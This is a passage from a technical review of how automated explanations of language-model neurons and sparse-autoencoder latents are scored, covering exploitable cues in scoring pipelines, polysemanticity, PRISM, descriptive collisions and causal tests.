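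The more common check is the shuffled-explanation control, which gives the scorer an explanation written for another unit. If the score barely drops, the scorer wasn't using the explanation. EleutherAI and Paulo et al. both reported scores for random explanations for comparison. *CoSy* (2024) applied the same idea to 50 neurons whose correct labels were known, and found high scores for correct labels and low scores for random ones. Shuffling measures how much one scorer relies on the explanation, while an explanation-free rule measures how much of the score is available to any scorer without it. Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items and drops to that rule's level or lower after shuffling.

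### Peaks at the centre of the excerpt

Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing runs, in which a language model judges marked tokens. Chen drew 500 latents at random from an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and examined 1,001 stored runs. The scorer was Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B in all but one run. A latent typically has 20 excerpts that activate it and five that don't. The pipeline crops each activating excerpt to 17 tokens around the latent's strongest activation, so that activation falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of these excerpts.

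This is enough to simulate the latents quite well. Take a rule that predicts 1 on the ninth token of every excerpt and 0 everywhere else. For an invented latent that fires with equal strength on the ninth token of its 20 activating excerpts and nowhere else, the rule predicts all 20 firings and makes five false predictions among 425 tokens. Its correlation is 0.89. In general, let $\pi$ be the share of tokens that are at the centre of an excerpt, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_o$ the average activations on central and other tokens, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of all the activations. Chen shows that the rule's score is

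$$r = \frac{(\mu_c - \mu_o)\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{\sigma}$$

This formula doesn't use the explanation. Real latents also fire near the centre and with varying strength, but the rule still averaged 0.732 over the 500 latents. This average shows what a simulator could score on these excerpts without an explanation. It doesn't show that any published simulation score is inflated, because Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for these excerpts, not simulation scores.

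The fuzzing results allow a more direct comparison. In an activating excerpt, the pipeline marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's highest, which nearly always includes the ninth token. In a non-activating excerpt, it marks tokens at random positions. Without reading the explanation, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. The rule scored higher than Gemini on 312 runs and lower on 59, and higher than Llama on 437 runs and lower on 23.

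The figure of 0.979 depends on reconstructed data, because Neuronpedia keeps the scorers' answers but not the marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. The code restarts the random number generator from the same value each time, so it marks the same positions in all of a latent's non-activating excerpts. In the rebuilt data, these positions almost never include the ninth token. If the positions varied freely, the ninth token would be marked by chance in about a fifth of the non-activating excerpts. The rule's accuracy would then fall to 0.880, and it would beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is too close to half to be clear evidence of an advantage. Chen worked out this case after seeing the main results.

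### The number and position of marks

A rule that only counts marks avoids this uncertainty, because the counts can be computed from activations that Neuronpedia does store. The pipeline gives each non-activating excerpt as many marks as an activating excerpt has active tokens on average, rounded up. But it leaves weakly active tokens unmarked in the activating excerpts, so non-activating excerpts have more marks (3.6 on average, compared with 1.9). A rule that answers "no" whenever an excerpt has the number of marks used for that latent's non-activating excerpts reached 0.969. The mismatch is probably accidental, since Neuronpedia says the random marks have "the same proportion" as in activating texts.

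Other pipelines have different cues. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token excerpts in which the peak can be anywhere, and the centre rule's score drops to 0.552, close to chance. But non-activating excerpts have more marks, averaging 19.9 compared with 9.2 for activating ones. Counting the marks scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, though this comparison covers only 27 runs on 12 latents.

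Chen also built test items for 50 latents with the current version of delphi, EleutherAI's scoring library. By default, delphi no longer centres the peak, but it always marks the position three quarters of the way through the excerpt in non-activating examples, while only 4.3% of activating examples have a mark there. A rule that answers "yes" whenever that position is unmarked is right on every non-activating example and 95.7% of the activating ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.978. While replicating the code, Chen noticed that 10 of each latent's 50 activating test examples had also been shown to the explainer, so delphi partly tests explanations on the texts they came from.

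For any rule that reads only the marks, there is a limit on how well it can do:

$$\mathrm{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D)$$

Here $D$ is the largest difference between the two kinds of excerpt in how often their marks have any given property. In delphi's examples, a mark appears at the special position in 100% of one kind and 4.3% of the other, so $D$ is at least 0.957. If the marks follow the same distribution in both kinds, $D$ is zero and the rule can do no better than guessing. The cue is also absent when a test has no marks. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, centres its excerpts but uses them for detection without marks, so these rules can't be applied to it.

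### Knowing only which texts are active

OpenAI's simulation data for GPT-2 XL have no marks, and the centre of the excerpt gives almost no information either, since a rule that always predicts firing there scored 0.004. But half of the texts in a top-and-random set are those on which the neuron fires most. A simulator can raise its score by predicting higher values throughout those texts, even if it cannot identify which tokens matter.

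To measure this gain, split the correlation into two parts. Let $a_{kt}$ be the real activation at token $t$ of text $k$, and $s_{kt}$ the simulated one. Write each as its average over the text plus a deviation from that average:

$$a_{kt} = \bar a_k + u_{kt}, \qquad s_{kt} = \bar s_k + v_{kt}$$

The deviations within each text add up to zero, so the cross-terms vanish from the numerator of the correlation. With $n_k$ tokens in text $k$, the numerator becomes

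$$\sum_{k,t}(a_{kt}-\bar a)(s_{kt}-\bar s) = \sum_{k,t} u_{kt}v_{kt} + \sum_k n_k(\bar a_k - \bar a)(\bar s_k - \bar s)$$

The sums of squares in the denominator split in the same way. Let $\eta_a^2$ be the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between text averages, and $\eta_s^2$ the same share for the simulated ones. Let $r_w$ be the correlation between the deviations, and $r_b$ the correlation between the text averages, weighted by text length. Dividing through gives

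$$r = r_w\sqrt{1-\eta_a^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_s^2} \;+\; r_b\,\eta_a\eta_s$$

The first, within-sequence term rewards finding the right tokens inside a text, and the second, between-sequence term rewards telling active texts from quiet ones. A predictor that gives every token in a text the same value has no within-text deviations, so $\eta_s = 1$, the first term disappears and the score is $r_b\eta_a$. If its values are the true text averages, $r_b = 1$ and the score is $\eta_a$, the highest any such predictor can reach.

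A predictor that only separates the active texts from the others can score well, because tokens in the active texts have higher activations on average and predicting that difference raises the correlation. The size of the gain depends on how often the neuron fires within each active text. Suppose a set has ten 64-token texts, and a neuron fires with equal strength on ten tokens in each of five texts and nowhere else. Predicting 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for every token in the others scores 0.29. If the neuron fires on only one token in each of the five, the same prediction scores 0.09.

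Chen calculated $\eta_a$ for 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, and it averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations of the same neurons averaged 0.160. The comparison is not quite fair, because $\eta_a$ is a ceiling that can only be calculated from the true activations. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top texts first. A cruder rule, which predicts 1 throughout those five texts and 0 elsewhere, scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data.

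GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so it could not have used this rule. It could only get the between-sequence part of the score by judging from the words whether a text fits the explanation, and that is a legitimate use of the explanation. The explanation "legal terms", for example, should lead a simulator to predict more activity in a court ruling than in a recipe. But the pooled score doesn't separate this broad recognition from the ability to pick out the right tokens. Chen recommends reporting the within-sequence correlation $r_w$ alongside the pooled score.

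### Building tests without the cues

Chen first tried to remove the position cue by joining four of Neuronpedia's cropped excerpts into one passage. This failed because the peaks moved to the centres of the four pieces, and a rule that predicted firing at those centres scored 0.496. Most of the passages also contained corrupted characters.

The centre rule scored only 0.003 on new excerpts cut from ordinary web text. For 49 of the latents, Chen cut 64-token windows around activating tokens, placing the peak at a random position each time, and added windows drawn at random. Most latents had five of each. Chen also had to put GPT-2's beginning-of-text marker in front of the text before computing activations. Without it, the model's vector for the first real token is abnormally large, and that token received a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation.

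The fix for fuzzing is to give each non-activating excerpt the marks of a randomly chosen activating excerpt for the same latent. Both kinds of excerpt then have the same distribution of marks, so by the formula above, rules that use only the marks must score at chance on average. Chen derived this fix but did not build or test it. The natural windows still mix active and random texts, so they don't remove the between-sequence cue, which is why Chen reports the two parts separately. The paper also recommends publishing every score alongside the result of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation.

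### Scores on natural windows

Chen's main simulator was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. It rated each token from 0 to 9 on how well it fitted the explanation. For comparison, Chen ran Meta's open Llama 3.1 8B with OpenAI's original simulation method.

| Predictor on the natural windows | Average correlation |
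|---|---|
| Jev, real explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all latents, chosen afterwards | 0.015 |
| Best position for each latent, chosen from its true activations | 0.171 |
| True average of each text | 0.166 |

These are good results for simulation scoring. With the real explanation, Jev beat its shuffled control on 46 of the 49 latents. It also beat the last two predictors in the table, which use information no simulator has. Of its 0.331, 0.285 came from within texts, so it was mostly finding the right tokens, not just the right texts. Llama also clearly beat its shuffled control, but it didn't beat the predictor that uses the best position for each latent.

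Jev's success shows that a simulator can meet Chen's standard, but not that the usual simulators do. TypeSafe AI does not disclose Jev's architecture or training data. When Chen tried two open models of the same type on OpenAI's neurons, they did no better with real explanations than with shuffled ones. Chen also planned to test a current language model as a simulator but did not run the test, so the closed models that many pipelines rely on remain untested on natural windows.

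On OpenAI's 400 neurons, Jev scored 0.197 with GPT-4's explanations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. About three quarters of the difference came from the between-sequence part of the score, and Jev had no lead when Chen compared the rank order of activations instead of their size. Jev may have seen OpenAI's data in training, since the data have been public since 2023. But its score fell to 0.017 when the explanations were shuffled, even though knowing which texts were active could have given it a score of up to 0.288. Jev evidently could not tell which texts were active without the right explanation.

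GPT-4's simulations also captured some of the variation in activation within texts, not just the difference between active and quiet texts. Their within-sequence correlation averaged 0.143, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that this within-text variation accounts for most of the 0.160.

Chen's standard can rule out a score even when the scorer read the explanations. On Neuronpedia's cropped excerpts, Jev scored 0.478, well below the centre rule, so by that standard its score is no evidence about the explanations. But when Chen shuffled the explanations, Jev kept only 6% of its score, so it was clearly reading them. A rule's high score shows that a test is easy to beat, but it doesn't show that a particular scorer beat it in the same way. Shuffling can also miss a scorer that combines the cue with the explanation. If three words in an excerpt fit the explanation,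 a scorer might favour the one nearest the middle of the excerpt. With another latent's explanation, no word would fit and the habit wouldn't show.

### Do the cues change which latents look best?

A cue that raised all the scores equally would not change a ranking of latents or explanations. Chen tested whether the cue harmed rankings, using Jev's scores for the 49 latents with both cropped excerpts and natural windows. The criterion, written down in advance, counted the cue as harmful if scores on the cropped excerpts followed the centre rule's scores more closely than they followed scores on the natural windows.

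The opposite happened. Jev's scores on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.732, while its scores on the cropped excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.512 with the centre rule's. Chen concluded that the test had not shown that the cue changes how latents are ranked. The average score did fall, from 0.478 on the cropped excerpts to 0.331 on the natural windows, and scores fell for 44 of the 49 latents. But the natural windows are also longer and contain a larger share of random text, so the cue may not explain the whole drop.

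The test could have missed a moderate effect. When Chen tried the criterion on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it detected harm only once the centre rule's weight reached about 0.6. Agreement between two halves of the same set was around 0.9, so a correlation of 0.732 is low enough to allow some reordering, whatever its cause. The code and the written criteria are due for release only when the paper is published, so outsiders can't yet check what Chen planned in advance.

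A second planned test checked whether the cue changes which explanation of a latent scores highest. Chen had Jev score 105 explanations of the 49 latents on both sets, and the same explanation scored highest on both for 36 latents. But the top explanation differed between two halves of a single set roughly as often as it did between the two sets, so ten windows per latent were too few to tell whether the cue had an effect.

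The language models in Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs also showed little sign of following the centre cue. In the runs for another 50 latents, each of three models faced 16 items on which the cue suggested the wrong answer. Each model accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating excerpts that had no mark at the centre, and rejected all five non-activating excerpts that had a mark there. Sixteen items are too few to rule out some influence. The models' accuracy tended to be higher on latents where counting marks worked well, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The models might have been using the count, or those latents might fire more sharply and be easier to judge.

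A model trained on cropped excerpts can learn to predict firing without explanations. Chen trained a small text model to predict firing from an explanation and an excerpt, using Neuronpedia's cropped excerpts for 360 latents. It scored 0.526 on 100 new latents. The same model trained with the explanations left blank scored 0.438, which is 83% as high. Its input still included the excerpts, so some of that score may come from learning which words tend to activate latents in general. On natural windows, the model trained with explanations scored only 0.193.

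## What happens when a neuron responds to several unrelated things?

OpenAI once listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic", meaning it seemed to respond to a single thing. Kopf and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, grouped the texts that activate the neuron most and had a language model describe each group. One description was about quantities and time periods, another about personal experiences or opinions, and a third about "a" or "an" before certain nouns, so no short phrase obviously covers all three.

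A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The standard pipeline allows one short explanation per neuron, so the explainer must either name one of the things and leave out the rest, or use a phrase vague enough to include them all.

### Superposition

Superposition is the leading account of why neurons are polysemantic. As Zhang and Wang explain it, drawing on 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues, a language model represents more concepts than a layer has dimensions, so several concepts have to share each neuron.

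A layer with two neurons can represent three concepts if concept A activates only the first neuron, B activates only the second, and C activates both. Later layers can still distinguish the concepts by the pattern across the two neurons, but each neuron responds to two unrelated concepts. The scheme fails when A and B occur at the same token, because together they produce the same pattern as C. If A and B each occur on one token in 100, independently, this happens on one token in 10,000.

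If this account is right, the meaningful unit is a combination of neurons, which is what a sparse autoencoder is meant to find. But some neurons may look polysemantic because they respond to one word with two senses, such as "cell" in texts about prisons and biology. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard measures of polysemanticity to a dataset of ambiguous words. For the neurons these measures flagged, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form and did not involve genuinely different concepts. The share would be lower in ordinary text, where fewer pairs contain the same ambiguous word, but the result shows that a neuron can respond to text on varied topics without being polysemantic.

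### How a one-phrase explanation scores

The following calculation is this reference's own. Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 1 on $k$ unrelated concepts and 0 elsewhere. Each concept appears on a share $p$ of tokens, and no two appear on the same token. The explanation names one concept, and a perfect simulator predicts 1 on that concept and 0 elsewhere. Over representative text, the correlation is

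$$r = \frac{p - kp^2}{\sqrt{kp(1-kp)}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-kp}{k(1-p)}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

If a neuron responds to two concepts, each on 1% of tokens, an explanation that names only one of them scores 0.70, although it misses half of the neuron's firing. With five such concepts the score is 0.44, and with ten it is 0.30. An explanation that names $m$ of the $k$ concepts scores about $\sqrt{m/k}$, so naming two out of three gives 0.82. This is above the 0.8 threshold OpenAI used for its best explanations, even though the explanation misses a third of the firing.

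Since the correlation is roughly the square root of precision times recall, an explanation that predicts twice as much firing as occurs would also score about 0.7, so the score alone can't show whether an explanation predicts too much firing or too little. In detection scoring, by contrast, if the positive examples come equally from $k$ concepts and the explanation names one, a perfect judge has a balanced accuracy of about $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/k)$, which is 0.75 for two concepts and 0.6 for five.

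Real neurons rarely respond to every concept with the same strength. If concept $i$ appears on a share $p_i$ of tokens and produces activation $h_i$, and the simulator predicts the right strength for the concepts it knows about, the score for rare concepts is roughly

$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{named}} p_i h_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} p_i h_i^2}}$$

Because the activations are squared, strong firing counts for more than frequent firing. Suppose A appears on 0.01% of tokens and produces an activation of 10, while B appears on 0.1% and produces an activation of 6. An explanation that names only A misses ten out of eleven firings but still scores 0.47 on representative text.

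On a top-and-random set, the same explanation would score close to 1, even though it misses over 90% of the neuron's firing. The five top texts given to the explainer would all be about A, and so would the five used for scoring. The five random texts contain 320 tokens, and the chance that none of them is B is $0.999^{320}$, or 73%. The score is then 1, provided B doesn't appear in the top texts either. If B appears once, and A once in each top text, the score is 0.97.

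Sampling more random text helps only if B is common enough. Zhang and Wang describe a unit that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A small random sample will probably contain neither. An explanation that mentions only Socrates would appear completely accurate, as would any wrong explanation that leads the judge to predict "does not fire" every time.

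A high score doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic. The score measures how well an explanation predicts the neuron's activations, regardless of how many concepts the explanation lists. If a neuron responds to five unrelated concepts, an explanation that lists all five can score 1.

### What weaker activations contain

An early documented case of a neuron responding more weakly to a second, unrelated concept comes from the image classifier ResNet-50. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* examined the model's neurons across their whole activation range. The images that activate neuron 136 most strongly show snow and skiing, but many of those that activate it less strongly show dogs and similar animals. Earlier methods described only the strongest activations, so they missed the dogs. Weaker activations don't always involve an unrelated concept, though. Neuron 140 in the same model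 responds to birds across the whole range, with different kinds of bird at different strengths.

The study replaced the single phrase with a weighted list of concepts. The simulated activation for an image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present and $w_i$ is a fitted weight. For neuron 136, the list starts with snowmobile (2.78), ski (2.60) and sled (1.97). The method adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept no longer improves the prediction enough.

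The researchers scored these lists by correlation on 10,000 random images not used for fitting. On ResNet-50, three earlier methods averaged between 0.09 and 0.19. The weighted lists averaged 0.29 when the concepts came from human labels and 0.38 when they came from an image-and-text model with a much larger vocabulary. Part of this gain comes from fitting the weights to the neuron's activations, which the earlier methods did not do. The difference between 0.29 and 0.38 shows that choosing better concepts can matter, not just listing more of them. Even the best lists left most of the variation in activation unexplained, since a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variance.

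Paulo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a latent of Gemma 2 9B. The explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, from the top examples. Examples from the whole activation range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. An explanation that also mentioned these raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The meanings are unrelated, but the words all contain "buff", so the latent may be responding to that string of letters rather than to several concepts.

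### PRISM: five descriptions for each unit

Kopf and colleagues designed PRISM for units that may respond to several things. They run 512-token excerpts of web text through the subject model and average the unit's activation over each excerpt. They then draw 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1%, rather than just the highest ones, so that concepts that activate the unit slightly less strongly still have a chance to appear.

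Another model converts each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups. For each group, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 excerpts with the highest average activations, where brackets mark the strongly activating tokens, and writes a description. Each unit therefore gets five descriptions, regardless of how many things it responds to.

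To measure how diverse the five descriptions are, the researchers convert them into vectors $v_1, \dots, v_5$ and average the cosine similarity of the ten possible pairs:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j} \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

Low similarity between a unit's descriptions suggests that the unit is polysemantic. Nearly all the descriptions of one unit mentioned units of time, so their similarity was high. The descriptions of another ranged over special occasions, US presidents and personal experiences.

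The researchers test the descriptions without a simulator. Gemini writes ten texts from each description, and the subject model processes them alongside 1,000 random texts. The AUC score is the share of pairs in which the text written from the description activates the unit more than the random text does. A useless description should score about 0.5. The table shows average scores for about 60 units per model, from three layers. For comparison, it includes scores for OpenAI's original explanations for GPT-2 XL. For the other models, the comparison explanations come from a 2025 method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that also uses a unit's effect on the output.

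| Units | Best of PRISM's five | Average of PRISM's five | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The 0.85 for GPT-2 XL is partly a result of taking the best of five descriptions. When the researchers gave each neuron five descriptions written for other neurons, the best of the five still averaged 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single explanation. PRISM's own descriptions therefore account only for the rise from 0.65 to 0.85, which is still substantial. A typical PRISM description is no better than OpenAI's (0.65 against 0.64), but PRISM does better overall because at least one of its five descriptions usually fits well.

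Neither column measures whether the five descriptions together account for the neuron's firing, although doing so is the main reason to write more than one. By the calculation above, an explanation that covers more of a neuron's concepts should raise the correlation from $1/\sqrt{k}$ towards 1. The researchers report no test of this, such as giving a simulator all five descriptions at once. PRISM also leaves out weaker activations by design. When the researchers applied it to lower parts of GPT-2 XL's activation range, the AUC fell, and the best of five descriptions averaged 0.69 in the lowest quarter. This drop is unsurprising, because an accurate description of low-activation texts should produce low-activation texts, which the AUC counts as failures.

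The results for latents are close to chance, and Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons have more reliable descriptions than latents. But the test may be unfair to latents. A latent that fires on one or two tokens barely changes the average over a 512-token text. The published formula also gives no credit for ties, so a description loses any comparison in which its latent does not fire on either text. This could explain why the average for Gemma 2 fell to 0.43, below what random guessing should give.

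As a small check, one co-author described the text groups for six units without seeing the model's descriptions, then rated how polysemantic each unit seemed. These ratings correlated strongly with the similarity scores, but six units and one annotator from the research team are too few to establish that the measure works in general.

### Are latents less polysemantic than neurons?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly in response to superposition, so one reply to the problem of polysemantic neurons is to stop explaining neurons. Paulo and colleagues compared the two kinds of unit with the same explainer and scorer. Because neurons are active on far more tokens than latents, they made the neurons sparser by counting only the 32 most active neurons at each token. The median scores were:

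| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Explanations of other latents | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Explanations of SAE latents scored much higher than those of neurons. Explanations of Llama's neurons scored about as well as those of an untrained SAE. On Gemma, explanations also scored higher for larger SAEs, as one would expect if having more latents means that fewer concepts share each one.

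The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to polysemanticity. Fuzzing and detection use yes-or-no questions, which suit latents because SAE training makes them inactive on most tokens. The size of a neuron's activation carries more information, which these tests ignore. Keeping only the 32 most active neurons also makes each neuron's firing depend on the other neurons' activations, which an explanation of one neuron can't predict. Still, these results agree with those of Cunningham and colleagues in the early layers of Pythia-70M, where latents also scored well above neurons on simulation.

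Latents can still combine different meanings. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, 18% to 32% of the active latents in each layer of GPT-2 do not distinguish between senses of the same word. One latent failed to separate the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". Increasing the SAE from about 32,000 to 128,000 latents left the proportion almost unchanged, so extra capacity does not seem to solve the problem.

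### Hidden polysemanticity in the most active latents

An average over all latents gives equal weight to a latent that fires constantly and one that hardly ever fires. Zhang and Wang argue that this hides a problem, because a few latents account for a large share of the total activation. In the typical SAE they examined, which had thousands of latents, the ten that fired most frequently contributed 7.8% of the activation on each input. For someone using an SAE to explain a model's behaviour, a wrong explanation of one of these latents does more damage than a wrong explanation of one that rarely fires.

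Their study starts from a demand on the whole set of latents. Each latent should be an "atomic interpretable unit", which means, among other things, that it stands for one concept and no other latent duplicates it. They rank latents by dominance, a latent's share of the total activation at a token, averaged over inputs:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

They then score latents separately in each quarter of the ranking. They give a language model the explanation and three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range, and ask it to order the texts by activation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

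Including a middle example matters for polysemantic units that respond to different things with different strengths. For 80 artificial units, the researchers compared a correct explanation with one that swapped the causes of strong and moderate activation. The correct explanation scored higher for all 80 units on the ranking test, for 67 when the task was to predict activations on a coarse scale, as in OpenAI's method, and for at most 22 on yes-or-no tests. So an explanation can do well on yes-or-no tests such as detection or fuzzing while confusing a unit's strongest concept with a weaker one.

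Across more than 600 SAEs and 28,000 latents, the judge ranked the three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The most dominant quarter scored worse in 65.2% of the SAEs. The difference varied by SAE type. In BatchTopK SAEs, a common type, accuracy rose from 61.5% for the most dominant quarter to 69.9% for the least dominant. In two of the seven types, the most dominant quarter did not score significantly worse.

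A difference of 2.3 percentage points is small, and a ranking score could be lower for reasons other than polysemanticity. Zhang and Wang ruled out some of these by showing that the deficit remained when they allowed longer explanations, compared latents that fire equally often, and tried different explainers and judges. They also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data in which they knew every concept, so they could measure directly, without a language model, whether a latent's firing stayed within one concept. The dominant latents again did worse. This is the best evidence for their interpretation, though artificial concepts may be much tidier than those of a language model.

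### One description for many latents

Splitting neurons into latents creates the opposite problem, where one description fits many units. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that human experts had labeled, and found only 235 different labels. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other.

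McCann measures how much a label reveals about which latent it belongs to. If there are $N$ latents and $n_a$ of them have label $a$, the information in bits is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Identifying one latent out of 722 takes 9.5 bits. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely latents.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for SAEs in general. Almost all the most common labels concern singular and plural nouns or verbs, so the collection seems to contain many latents from a narrow area of grammar. The latents also come from different layers and two models, and the same label can be correct for a plural-noun latent in each of ten layers. But some repeated labels omit differences between latents. In their notes, the annotators distinguish "plural nouns" latents that fire in algebra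 from those that fire in scientific writing, and over half of the 70 notes contain hedges such as "mostly" or "except".

McCann proves that detection can't distinguish two latents with the same explanation if they fire on exactly the same test texts, and correctly argues that simulation has a similar weakness. That condition is strict, however. Suppose that $m$ latents divide the plural nouns equally among themselves according to context, and all have the label "plural nouns". Each latent then fires only $1/m$ as much as the label predicts. On representative text, the score would be about $1/\sqrt{m}$, the same as for a label that names only one of a neuron's $m$ concepts. Simulation scoring can therefore expose a shared label only if the latents fire in different places and the scoring texts include those places.

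To test for both cases, McCann proposes a discrimination score. For each latent, the tester finds other latents that often fire on the same texts, then collects texts that activate only one latent of each pair. A judge given the explanation should consider the right latent's texts more likely to activate it. A label that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5. The test needs roughly 32 times as much computation as detection, and McCann has not yet run it. The paper also doesn't measure collisions among machine-written explanations. McCann expects more collisions among those, but identical wording may be less common because they are often much longer than these human labels, which average three words.

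*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, counts a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence, and successful prediction on new positive and negative examples as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires difficult counterexamples and proof that the description distinguishes the latent from similar ones. By these criteria, an ordinary simulation score is moderate evidence at best.

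### Three reasons for a low score

A unit can score low because it responds to several concepts, because it responds to one thing that has no short name, or because the explainer missed a pattern it could have described. You can't tell which from the score alone. Because poor explanations and simulator mistakes also lower the score, there is no reason to treat the result of the $1/\sqrt{k}$ formula as the number of concepts a typical neuron responds to. For the average score of 0.147 in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, that result would be 46 equally common concepts.

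A poor explainer is the easiest of the three to identify, because someone can write a better explanation and score it again. In one of Paulo and colleagues' examples, the explainer saw texts from a latent's whole activation range and produced a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection. When the same explainer saw only the texts that activated the latent most strongly, it described food and leftovers, and the score rose to 0.89. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia labelled as third-person singular verbs. Texts written from that label did not activate it, because the latent fires on the word "Hates" in film titles.

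People can also find patterns that models miss. In Paulo and colleagues' tests on 100 latents, human explanations had a median simulation score of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for those from the best language model. The human explanations showed no clear advantage on fuzzing and detection, which take less compute, so simulation picked up a difference that those scores did not. Even if no new explanation raises the score, people and models may all have missed the pattern.

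It is hard to tell whether a neuron or latent responds to several concepts or to one concept that has no name. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that makes the model write words connected with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. Someone who looked only at those texts might conclude that the latent was polysemantic, although its effect on the output is easy to describe.

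PRISM's similarity measure can be wrong in the same way. Huang and colleagues' "days of the week" neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on". Clustering by meaning would probably put the days in one group and the companies in another, and the two descriptions would look unrelated. But a single grammatical rule about what follows "on" might cover both groups. Listing both groups would raise the simulation score whether the neuron follows one rule or responds to two separate concepts.

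Testing the neuron on new topics would show whether it follows one rule or responds to two concepts better than a higher score on familiar topics would. If it also fires on "Tuesday", "Twitter" and "television" after "on", but not without it, it more likely follows one rule. If it fires only on days and technology companies, whether or not they follow "on", it probably responds to two concepts. Simulation, detection, fuzzing and PRISM's AUC don't include this comparison, so a researcher who wants to know why a score is low has to design it for that neuron.

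## Do well-scored explanations pick out neurons that the model uses?

Simulation, detection and fuzzing scores depend only on when a unit fires. Suppose someone sets one MLP neuron's output vector to zero. The neuron still fires on the same tokens, because the MLP block computes its activation before multiplying it by the output vector. Its explanation therefore keeps the same score, even though the firing no longer affects the rest of the model.

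Training probably makes such extreme cases rare, because it adjusts a neuron's weights according to their effect on the model's predictions. A high score might therefore still help identify the neurons the model relies on for a given concept. To test this, researchers have to change activations and observe the output.

### Encoded and used information

A neuron encodes a piece of information if an observer could work it out from the neuron's activation. The model uses that information if changing the activation changes the output in the corresponding way. Huang and colleagues take this distinction from 2022 work by Antverg and Belinkov. The distinction matters most to people who want to edit a model, because changing neurons that merely encode a concept would not change the model's behaviour.

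A minimal example comes from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Suppose that two neurons always have the same activation, and that the model's output is simply the activation of neuron 2:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_2$$

Suppose two neurons both fire on years, have equal activations on every text, and correlate perfectly with the output. The explanation "years" gets the same score for each. But raising neuron 1's activation by 1 changes nothing, while raising neuron 2's by 1 raises the output by 1. Testing on more text wouldn't reveal this difference, because the activations would still be equal.

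### Ablation scoring

Bills and colleagues did have a score that involves the model's output. In ablation scoring, they run the subject model on a text while forcing one neuron to take the activations that the simulator predicted, and measure how far the model's next-token predictions move. They compare this with the movement caused by holding the neuron at its mean. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

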